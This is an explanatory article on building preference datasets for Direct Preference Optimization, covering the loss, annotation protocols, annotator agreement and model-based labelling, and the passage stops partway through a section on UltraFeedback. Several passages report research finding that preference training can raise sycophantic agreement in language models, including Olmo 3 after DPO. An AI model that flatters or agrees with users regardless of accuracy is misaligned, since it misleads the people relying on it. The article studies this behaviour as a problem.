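# Building Preference Datasets for Direct Preference Optimization

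## What a preference triplet is and how DPO learns from it

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training record is a preference triplet, which holds a prompt, the answer an annotator preferred, and one the annotator liked less. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then have the language model generate answers and reinforce those the reward model scores highly. DPO does not use a reward model, and in its basic form the language model generates no answers during training. The model can learn about preferences only from the records,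 so much depends on how they were made.

### The models and the record

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. As Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), it predicts each token from the ones before it until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so we can treat the model as a probability distribution over every possible answer to a prompt. In this view, researchers call the model in training the *policy*.

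The probability of a whole answer is tiny. If an answer has 60 tokens, each with a probability of one half, its probability is about one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Practitioners therefore work with natural logarithms, and the log-probability of that answer is about −42. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable answer.

Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO. SFT trains the model to imitate good answers. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each token of those answers more probable. This teaches the model to answer in the expected form. DPO also learns from bad answers, which plain SFT doesn't use. It normally starts from the SFT model and keeps a frozen copy, the *reference model*, against which it measures all later changes in probability.

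Each DPO training example is a *preference triplet*, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Suppose a user pastes in an email about a budget meeting, writes "Summarise this email in two sentences", and gets four candidate answers.

| Answer | Content | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accurate | Two sentences, as the user asked |
| B | Accurate | Five sentences |
| C | Wrong date | Two sentences |
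| D | Accurate, and flatters the user | Long |

An annotator who compares A with C and prefers A produces this record:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Summarise this email in two sentences. (The email follows.) |
| Chosen | The budget meeting has moved to Thursday 12 March at 10:00. Please send your figures to Dana by Tuesday. |
| Rejected | The budget meeting has moved to Friday 13 March at 10:00. Please send your figures to Dana by Tuesday. |

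Software formats differ only in detail. PyTorch's *Preference Datasets* gives an example about a hole in a pair of trousers, where "Fix the hole" is the chosen answer and "Take them off" is the rejected one. The chosen and rejected fields each store the entire conversation, so the prompt appears twice and has to be identical both times. The prompt can include earlier turns or tool output. In this example, the software masks the prompt's tokens, so only the answer's tokens count in training.

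### From a comparison to a loss

Annotators disagree, and the same person may choose differently on another day. A theory of preferences therefore has to predict probabilities of choices. DPO uses a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

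The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The model makes the strong assumption that one number can sum up accuracy, length, tone and everything else. It cannot represent a population of annotators who mostly prefer A to B, B to D and D to A.

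RLHF estimates these scores with a reward model, then trains the policy to maximize the score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues took the known formula for the best policy under this objective and solved it for the score. An answer's score equals a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is impractical to compute, but Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels when both answers are to the same prompt. This is why a triplet needs two answers to one prompt.

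What remains is the DPO loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a single record it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model. If the policy started as a copy of the reference model, each logarithm of a ratio is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The scaled difference $u$ is therefore positive when the chosen answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one. $\sigma(u)$ is the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the annotator's choice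 when the policy is used in place of the reward model. Training minimises the average loss over all records.

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. With $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ for the policy's current log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w\,(\nabla_\theta \ell_c - \nabla_\theta \ell_r), \qquad w = \sigma(-u)$$

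The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly this record affects the update.

A worked example with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability at the start (reference model) | −42 | −34 |
| Log-probability now (policy) | −40 | −35 |
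| Change | +2 | −1 |

The difference between the changes is 2 − (−1) = 3, so $u$ = 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Then $\sigma(0.3)$ = 0.574 and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start, the policy and the reference model were identical, so $u$ was 0 and the loss was log 2 = 0.693 for every pair. The weight has fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-0.3)$ = 0.426. At $u$ = −2 it would be 0.88, and at $u$ = 4 it would be 0.02. Records on which the policy has moved the wrong way therefore get the most weight, and records on which it has moved far in the right direction get almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

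In the example, the rejected answer is still about 150 times more probable than the chosen one, down from about 3,000 times at the start. The loss measures how far the two answers' log-probabilities have moved relative to each other since training began, so a policy can reach a low loss while still being more likely to write the rejected answer. The chosen answer's probability doesn't have to rise either. If its log-probability had fallen from −42 to −43 while the rejected answer's fell from −34 to −38, $u$ would again be 0.3 and the loss again 0.554. Lambert warns of this in *Lecture 6* and points to a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the chosen answers' log-probability drifted down while their lead over the rejected ones grew. When both answers lose probability, the lost probability goes to answers that no annotator has looked at.

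The constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. To reach $u$ = 1, the chosen answer's log-probability must rise by 10 units relative to the rejected answer's when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 1 unit when $\beta$ is 1. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further, with more risk of overfitting to the records.

### What a triplet leaves out

Nothing in the loss refers to the annotator's reasons. DPO gets to use which answer won, never why it won or by how much.

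In the email example, A and C differ in the date, so a record that prefers A to C is fairly clean evidence in favour of accuracy. A and B differ in length. A and D differ in both length and flattery, and one record cannot separate the two. If an annotator has only C and D to choose from and picks D because its date is right, the judgement is sensible, but training on it makes long, flattering answers more probable relative to short, plain ones, as well as favouring the right date.

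Something of this kind seems to happen in real datasets. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agrees sycophantically with users at each stage of its training. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. Pairs that simply set a stronger model's answer against a weaker model's led to more sycophantic agreement than pairs whose winner GPT-4.1 had picked. These comparisons trace the increase to the DPO stage, but they do not by themselves identify which feature of the answers caused it.

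The strength of a preference is also lost. An annotator may consider C's wrong date far worse than B's three unnecessary sentences, yet "A over C" and "A over B" both start training with weight 0.5. After that, their weights depend on how the policy has changed, not on how strongly the annotator felt. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) proposes using a reward model to estimate the gap between the two responses, with a loss that requires a larger lead for the preferred response when the gap is larger. In experiments on reducing toxic text, this did better than plain DPO, especially with small datasets.

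Repeated votes would also recover some of the lost information. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B and all 100 votes go into the dataset as separate records, the combined loss is lowest at $u$ ≈ 1, the gap that corresponds to a 73% preference under the Bradley-Terry model. With only one vote per pair, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as $u$ grows.

### The standard pipeline

Rafailov and colleagues set out the procedure in two steps:

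1. For every prompt, sample two answers from the reference model and have people label which one they prefer.
2. Train the policy to minimise the DPO loss on the resulting triplets, with a chosen value of $\beta$.

Sampling from the reference model keeps the pairs close to what the policy would generate, though Rafailov and colleagues added that practitioners would often rather reuse a public dataset. The labeller also doesn't have to be a person. In Rafailov and colleagues' most controlled experiment, the model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive completion in each pair.

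DPO's early results were good for such a simple method. With GPT-4 as judge, a DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with the usual RLHF algorithm. These experiments date from 2023 and used models of at most 6 billion parameters. DPO's simpler training setup has held up better as an argument for the method. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that classic RLHF must hold four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two.

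The effect of preference pairs depends partly on the SFT model that DPO starts from. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk that draws on their work on Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) report that the lower-scoring of two SFT models scored well above the other after both had gone through DPO. Pairs that work well on one SFT model may therefore not work as well on another.

### DPO in current training

In the open recipes of 2024, DPO came between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer, for instance by running tests on its code. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, find the same order in Olmo 3 at the end of 2025, but date a break to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning the centrepiece of its R1 model. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training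 recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes then. Lambert guesses that DPO smooths the rough edges left by imitating the outputs of many other models, and that cleaner recipes have fewer of them. Practice varies in reports from 2026. Mellum 2 goes straight from SFT to RLVR, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, as a way to give the policy a head start that takes little compute. In *Ministral 3* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), DPO comes after reinforcement learning and brings the model closer to what users like. Lambert concludes in the lecture that DPO leads to a good model but not the best one. That seems fair for the laboratories that publish their methods, but there is little evidence about the others.

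Many studies of preference data report an AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. A statistical correction then estimates how often the model would win if both answers were the same length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added this correction because the raw win rate was easy to inflate. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

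Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give this figure after each stage for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, along with other tests:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

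According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, preference tuning shapes taste well and correctness poorly, and developers often skip it for tasks with checkable answers. The mathematics scores are evidence against the claim about correctness, at least for Olmo 3, whose developers built their pairs to contrast strong reasoning with weak. The IFEval row fits the guide better. A program can check an instruction like "in two sentences" by counting, and on such instructions DPO lowered the model's score by two points, while reinforcement learning then raised it by twelve. It is much harder for a program to check whether a summary picks out what the reader of the email needs to know, so comparing two answers is still useful there.

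## How human annotators compare two answers

In the earliest preference datasets, human annotators read a prompt and two answers, and picked the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers rely on these choices because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer. How well the choices capture what people want depends a good deal on how developers set up the task.

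### The annotation task

A typical session goes as follows:

1. The annotator studies written guidelines on what makes one answer better than another.
2. The annotator reads the prompt, any earlier conversation, and two answers side by side. The software shuffles their positions, so a habit of picking the left one doesn't favour either model.
3. The annotator picks the better answer. Some interfaces also offer a tie, or an option for pairs in which both answers are bad.
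4. The annotator marks how strong the preference is, for instance "slightly better" or "much better".
5. In some projects, the annotator then writes a short reason or corrects the better answer.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines an annotator's preference as a function with three values: 1 for one answer, −1 for the other and 0 for indifference. A preference triplet cannot record indifference, so developers either drop ties or forbid them. Forbidding them yields a label for every pair, but annotators who see no difference then have to guess, and the dataset does not distinguish their guesses from firm choices.

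Corrections can produce unusually clean triplets. In the email example, suppose an annotator prefers B (accurate, five sentences) to C (two sentences, wrong date) and then cuts B down to two sentences. The developer can use the shortened B as the chosen answer and the original B as the rejected one. These two differ in little except length, whereas B and C differ in both length and accuracy. The drawback is that the policy may be unlikely to produce the chosen answer, since a person partly wrote it.

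### Comparisons, rankings and scores

A single comparison gives one triplet. An annotator who ranks *k* answers gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 triplets, because each answer is preferred to every answer below it. If someone ranks the four email summaries A, B, D, C, the developer gets six triplets. Asking only for the best of four gives three, because the order of the other answers is unknown. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, expanded Community Alignment, a dataset of four-way choices, in this way and got 32,891 pairs from 10,964 choices. Triplets from one ranking share answers, so they are not independent. If the annotator overlooks a mistake in A, all three triplets that include A are wrong.

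A ranking also gives some information about how far apart the answers are in quality, since the first-place answer is probably further from the fourth than from the second. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers often discard this information and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected".

With absolute scores, the annotator grades each answer separately, say from 1 to 5. The higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and equal scores give no triplet. Scores also show whether both answers are bad. But one annotator may give a 4 where another would give a 3, so it is safer to compare scores from the same annotator.

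The annotation format can reverse a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites psychology experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but rated the other higher. The same annotator could therefore produce opposite triplets from the same two answers, depending on whether they choose between the answers or rate each one.

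### Three protocols

Anthropic described an early large collection of human comparisons, known as HH-RLHF, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA released both their data and their full guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

| | HH-RLHF | Llama 3 | HelpSteer3-Preference |
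|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, plus freelancers on Upwork | Not published | Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions |
| Size | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm | Not published | 40,476 pairs |
| Who judges a pair | The person chatting with the model | The person chatting with the model | Three to five people, independently |
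| Strength scale | Yes | Four levels, from "marginally" to "significantly" better | Six levels, from −3 to +3 without 0 |
| What developers left out | The weakest preferences | The two weaker levels | Ties and large disagreements |

Anthropic's workers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two answers and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that answer. In a second version, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* answer. Training harmlessness on those comparisons requires putting the worker's choice in the rejected field.

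Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic then assessed these workers by the quality of their side of the conversation and didn't check their labels, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. A dataset built this way can reflect the tastes of a very small group.

For Llama 3, each pair came from two different models, which made the answers more varied. Annotators could edit the chosen answer or prompt the model to improve it, so some of the data ranks three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. General English conversation made up 82% of the comparisons and coding 7%. Meta collected the data in rounds and used only the latest batches for DPO.

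In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators for science prompts needed a relevant degree, and those for coding prompts needed experience as software engineers. A single vote of "neither response is valid" removed the pair. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues kept the three votes that were closest together, dropped the pair if these differed by more than two points, and rounded the average of the three to a whole number. For example, if five annotators vote −3, −2, −2, +1 and +2, the three closest votes average −2.3, so the final label is −2, "Response 1 is better". The label doesn't show that two of the five annotators preferred Response 2.

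The strength levels may also depend on who trains the annotators. Labels cluster around −2 and +2 in the general, science and coding parts, where the data vendor Scale AI supplied the annotators, and around 0 in the multilingual part, where a different vendor did. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI encourages firmer judgements, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Whatever the cause, keeping only pairs marked *better* or stronger would remove a far larger share of the multilingual data than of the rest.

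### The guidelines applied to the email

Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference must flag and skip any task that contains real people's names or email addresses, so they would not label the email example if its message about Dana and a budget meeting were real. They also skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. People often ask language models about these things, and a policy can learn little about them from data collected under such rules.

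In an invented email example, the user asked for two sentences. Answer B is accurate but five sentences long, and answer C keeps to two sentences but gets the date wrong. The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness and completeness, clarity, length, and complexity of language. B is more helpful, because someone who relied on C would turn up on the wrong day. Under correctness, however, the guidelines put following instructions before factual accuracy, which favours C.

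Wang and colleagues partly resolve the conflict by asking annotators to weigh the impact of mistakes instead of counting them. In their example, an answer that names the wrong football champion is worse than one that names the right champion but gets both the date and place of the final wrong. In the email, the reader most needs the meeting date, so B should win.

The strength of the preference is less clear. Annotators should choose "much better" if one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, which favors B over C, but also if one answer follows all instructions and the other doesn't, which favors C over B. Careful annotators will probably still choose B, but three of them could easily give three different strengths.

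Under the guidelines, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter answer when two are tied. If the user had asked only for a summary and an annotator found A and B equally good, the annotator would slightly prefer A because it is shorter.

### How often annotators agree

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs on which two annotators pick the same answer. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. OpenAI used a test to screen its roughly 40 contractors, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among those who labelled the training data and 77.3% among a separate group that produced none of it. In *TaP* (2025), where annotators could also declare a tie, agreement was close to 80%. These figures come from different tasks, and any project can raise its agreement by choosing pairs with an obvious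 winner.

Two people who flip coins also agree half the time. *Chance-corrected agreement* takes this into account. A common version is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If $p_e$ is 0.5, as with two options in shuffled positions, Anthropic's 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26 and OpenAI's 72.6% to 0.45.

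Wang and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.89, but it measures something different. They use a weighted version, in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two votes, so a disagreement between −3 and +3 is penalized nine times as heavily as one between −1 and +1. They also calculated kappa after removing outlying votes, which they list among the reasons for the high value. In the example with five votes, only −3, −2 and −2 would count.

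Two annotators can disagree often even when each is usually right. If each is right with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For $p$ = 0.7, that is only 58%. By the same formula, 63% agreement would be consistent with annotators who are right about 75% of the time, and 72.6% agreement with annotators who are right about 84% of the time.

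*Test-retest agreement* compares a person's judgement of a pair with their judgement of the same pair at a later date. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that used personal information about them and one that did not. After three days, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

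| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 failures may be shifts to a tie, not reversals. The sample is small. Even if we treat the 75 judgements as independent, the true overall rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Still, the difference is in the expected direction and supports Anthropic and Meta's earlier practice of dropping weak preferences. The researchers who ran the retest also trained their own preference model only on "much better" pairs.

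### Adding more votes

If annotators make independent mistakes, a majority vote is more reliable than a single vote. Suppose each annotator is right with probability 0.7. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

With five annotators, the same calculation gives 0.837. The first two extra votes add about eight percentage points, and the next two add about five.

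Collecting several votes per pair leaves less money for new pairs. A budget of 30,000 votes covers 30,000 pairs with one vote each and 70% correct labels, or 10,000 pairs with three votes each and 78% correct labels. Anthropic collected one vote per pair and hoped that variety would make up for the lack of checking, while NVIDIA collected several.

More votes remove careless mistakes, but they can also make labels less accurate when most annotators make the same mistake. If the wrong answer is more convincing, for example, each annotator may have only a 40% chance of choosing the right one. A majority of three is then right 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%.

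### Errors or differences in values

All this assumes that one of the two answers is better. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise from signal in annotators' disagreements. Noise comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and developers can usually fix the cause. Signal arises when a judgement depends on annotators' own beliefs and experience. The paper argues that developers should record and study this second kind of disagreement.

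Disagreement between annotators about A and C is noise, because C gets the email's date wrong and anyone who prefers it has missed the mistake. A and D are harder to compare because both are accurate, but D is longer and flatters the user. The instruction to write two sentences counts against D. If the user had set no limit, 60 out of 100 annotators might prefer A, the plain summary, and 40 might prefer D, the warm one. A majority vote would turn this split into "A over D", the same label that a unanimous vote would produce.

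*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. It also cites PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, where preferences depended on the person and the context. On this view, labeling by majority vote means deciding whose preferences count, even unintentionally.

Developers can instead keep the split in votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this on data that includes HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using "soft labels" that record the share of votes for each answer. DPO then settles at a limited gap between the two answers, as in the earlier example of 73 votes out of 100. This prevents overconfidence, but there is still only one policy for everyone, so the 40 people who like warm summaries weaken the push towards plain ones without getting the warm summaries they want.

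Ghafouri and colleagues think that both sides of this dispute assume too much, because some votes don't express a preference. They cite survey research from the 1960s, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random answers. Other people form a preference on the spot, and the wording or order of the options sways them. Annotators may also understand the question differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, so a retest would not reveal the problem, but clearer guidelines might fix it.

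When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from an experiment in which people rated how harmful prompts were, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that cleaning a dataset changes what a model learns from it, but not that the remaining labels are closer to the truth. Rating harm is also more abstract than choosing between two texts, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

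Retests could settle part of the dispute. If two people have identical tastes but each repeats their own choices only 68% of the time, they will agree with each other only about 68% of the time. Low agreement between people is therefore evidence of different values only if each person repeats their own choices clearly more often than they agree with others. Without retests, it is reasonable to use the majority vote on matters of fact and keep every annotator's vote on matters of taste.

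### What annotators reward without being told to

Annotators may favour answers that agree with the user. A 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues made this a standard explanation for sycophancy in language models. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the study found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in HH-RLHF. People also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

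More recent evidence suggests the effect is smaller and less uniform. In three datasets with human labels, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with or challenged the user. One dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own questions.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
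|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Among pairs where one answer was more agreeable than the other, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Part of this preference is harmless, because the better answer should agree when a user makes a correct factual claim. The gap in such cases was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

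The datasets diverge in the worrying cases, where the user is wrong. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the protocol matters. People who vote on answers to their own questions may like to hear that they are right, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a project about differing values. But the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the protocol may not fully explain the difference.

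A small average bias can still matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of correct claims could teach a model that agreeing is good in itself. How far this happens is uncertain, because the evidence linking preference data to sycophantic models is mostly observational, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) takes the theoretical results to mean that training can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the bias in the comparisons. Human annotators can't be the only cause, since Olmo 3 also became more sycophantic after DPO on pairs that no person had judged.

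Annotators also reward answers that look well supported. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", but it didn't expect them to check many facts. They often preferred answers with links that didn't work. A link makes an answer look reliable, and few people click on it. This is only indirect evidence about whether people prefer a more confident tone.

The evidence on length is more direct. In the retest study's statistical model of 291 clear preferences, the two strongest predictors of a win were how many more headings one answer had and how much longer it was. An increase of one standard deviation in these differences multiplied the odds of a win by about 1.9 for headings and 1.8 for length. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, and the model only partly controls for that.

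Instructions may not stop annotators from considering length. The HelpSteer3 guidelines allow length to decide a comparison only when everything else is tied, yet 31% of the annotators' written reasons contained a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "longer". Some of these annotators probably meant that an answer was complete, and some were praising short answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, recommends separate labels for style, so that a developer can distinguish a preference for longer answers from one for better answers.

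### Controlling quality

Annotators sometimes guess, because they are tired or because guessing is quicker than reading. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless judgement as a coin flip. If 90% of attentive people would prefer A in some pair, an annotator who pays attention 70% of the time will pick A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. The paper also cites reports that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noise.

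Such annotators are hard to catch, because most comparisons have no answer key. Many companies compare annotators' labels with an expert's on a sample of the pairs, but an annotator may disagree with the expert for good reasons. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking annotators against their own earlier labels instead. In their model, an attentive annotator would repeat the choice in the example above 82% of the time, and someone who always guesses would repeat it 50% of the time. The check works only on pairs with a clear favourite, because without one both annotators would repeat their choice 50% of the time.

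Simple attention checks catch the worst cases. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in models' answers, includes a question with a verifiable answer and uses labels only from people who answer it correctly. The retest study removed 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed checks or other odd behaviour. After such filtering, averages over many votes can be very stable. When *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its data into random halves, the two halves gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. But stable averages are little evidence that any single record is reliable, and a bias that most annotators share would show up in both halves.

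Pay also affects quality. Anthropic found it easier to get very good work on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. The retest study paid 14 dollars an hour. Liu, Wang and colleagues also analyse two kinds of bonus mathematically. A company can pay a fixed bonus to annotators who pass a threshold, or a bonus that rises steadily with their measured quality. As the number of checked labels grows, the rising bonus approaches the ideal result faster. Checking 100 labels instead of 25 cuts the gap from the ideal to about a quarter of its size with the rising bonus, and to about two fifths with the fixed bonus. These are theoretical rates, and real annotators may respond differently.

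Projects differ most in the tools they let annotators use. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference could search the web but could not use language models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, allowed both. They required a web search for factual claims and had annotators use a language model to run any code, but a person had to make the final decision. To test how much this helped, they trained reward models on labels from three versions of the task and averaged the models' scores over several benchmarks.

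| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same people labelled a different set of pairs in each version. Reward models trained on these sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so differences between the sets could explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2. The 3.2-point gain is in reward models, and a policy trained with DPO on the same labels might gain more or less.

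Requiring Anthropic's workers to search the web would probably have exposed the dead links they liked. If annotators are allowed to use language models, tired ones may accept whatever the model suggests, and the dataset will then contain the model's preferences labeled as human ones.

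## How a language model or reward model does the labelling

Since tired annotators may accept whatever a language model suggests, developers can also have the model label the answers directly. A model can label far more answers than people can, using a standard the developer writes. But when one model labels a whole dataset, its biases affect every record.

Developers use three kinds of model annotator:

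| Annotator | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring judge | The prompt and one answer, often with a rubric that describes each score | A score, for instance from 1 to 5, sometimes with reasons |
| Comparing judge | The prompt and two answers | A winner, or a score for each answer |
| Reward model | The prompt and one answer | One number, without reasons |

The judges that score or compare responses are ordinary language models that follow written instructions, so a developer can change their criteria by editing a few sentences. A reward model takes no instructions, so the developer has to retrain it on new comparisons to change its criteria.

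The three methods also differ in how many calls they need and how often they produce ties. With five answers to a prompt, a scoring judge or reward model needs five calls. A comparing judge needs ten to cover every pair, or twenty if it sees each pair in both orders. A judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often give two answers the same score, while a reward model's decimal scores almost never tie.

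### Labels from a constitution

Anthropic popularized the use of a model for these labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles for choosing the less harmful of two answers. For each pair, they picked a principle at random and gave a language model a multiple-choice question with the answers as options A and B. They then recorded the probability the model gave each option. If it gave A 0.30 and B 0.10, dividing by the sum would give A a label of 0.75. These "soft" labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1.

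The method had trouble when the model reasoned in writing before it answered. By the end of its reasoning, the model had usually committed to one option, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and no longer reflected uncertainty. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of only 0.41, so this limit kept the target score difference for each label small.

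Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 comparisons labelled by a language model for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning, since DPO did not yet exist. Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, but with too much training the models used stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human annotators, the same change would have required new guidelines and another round of labelling.

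### UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, applied model labelling to general conversation. They built the dataset in three steps:

1. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets.
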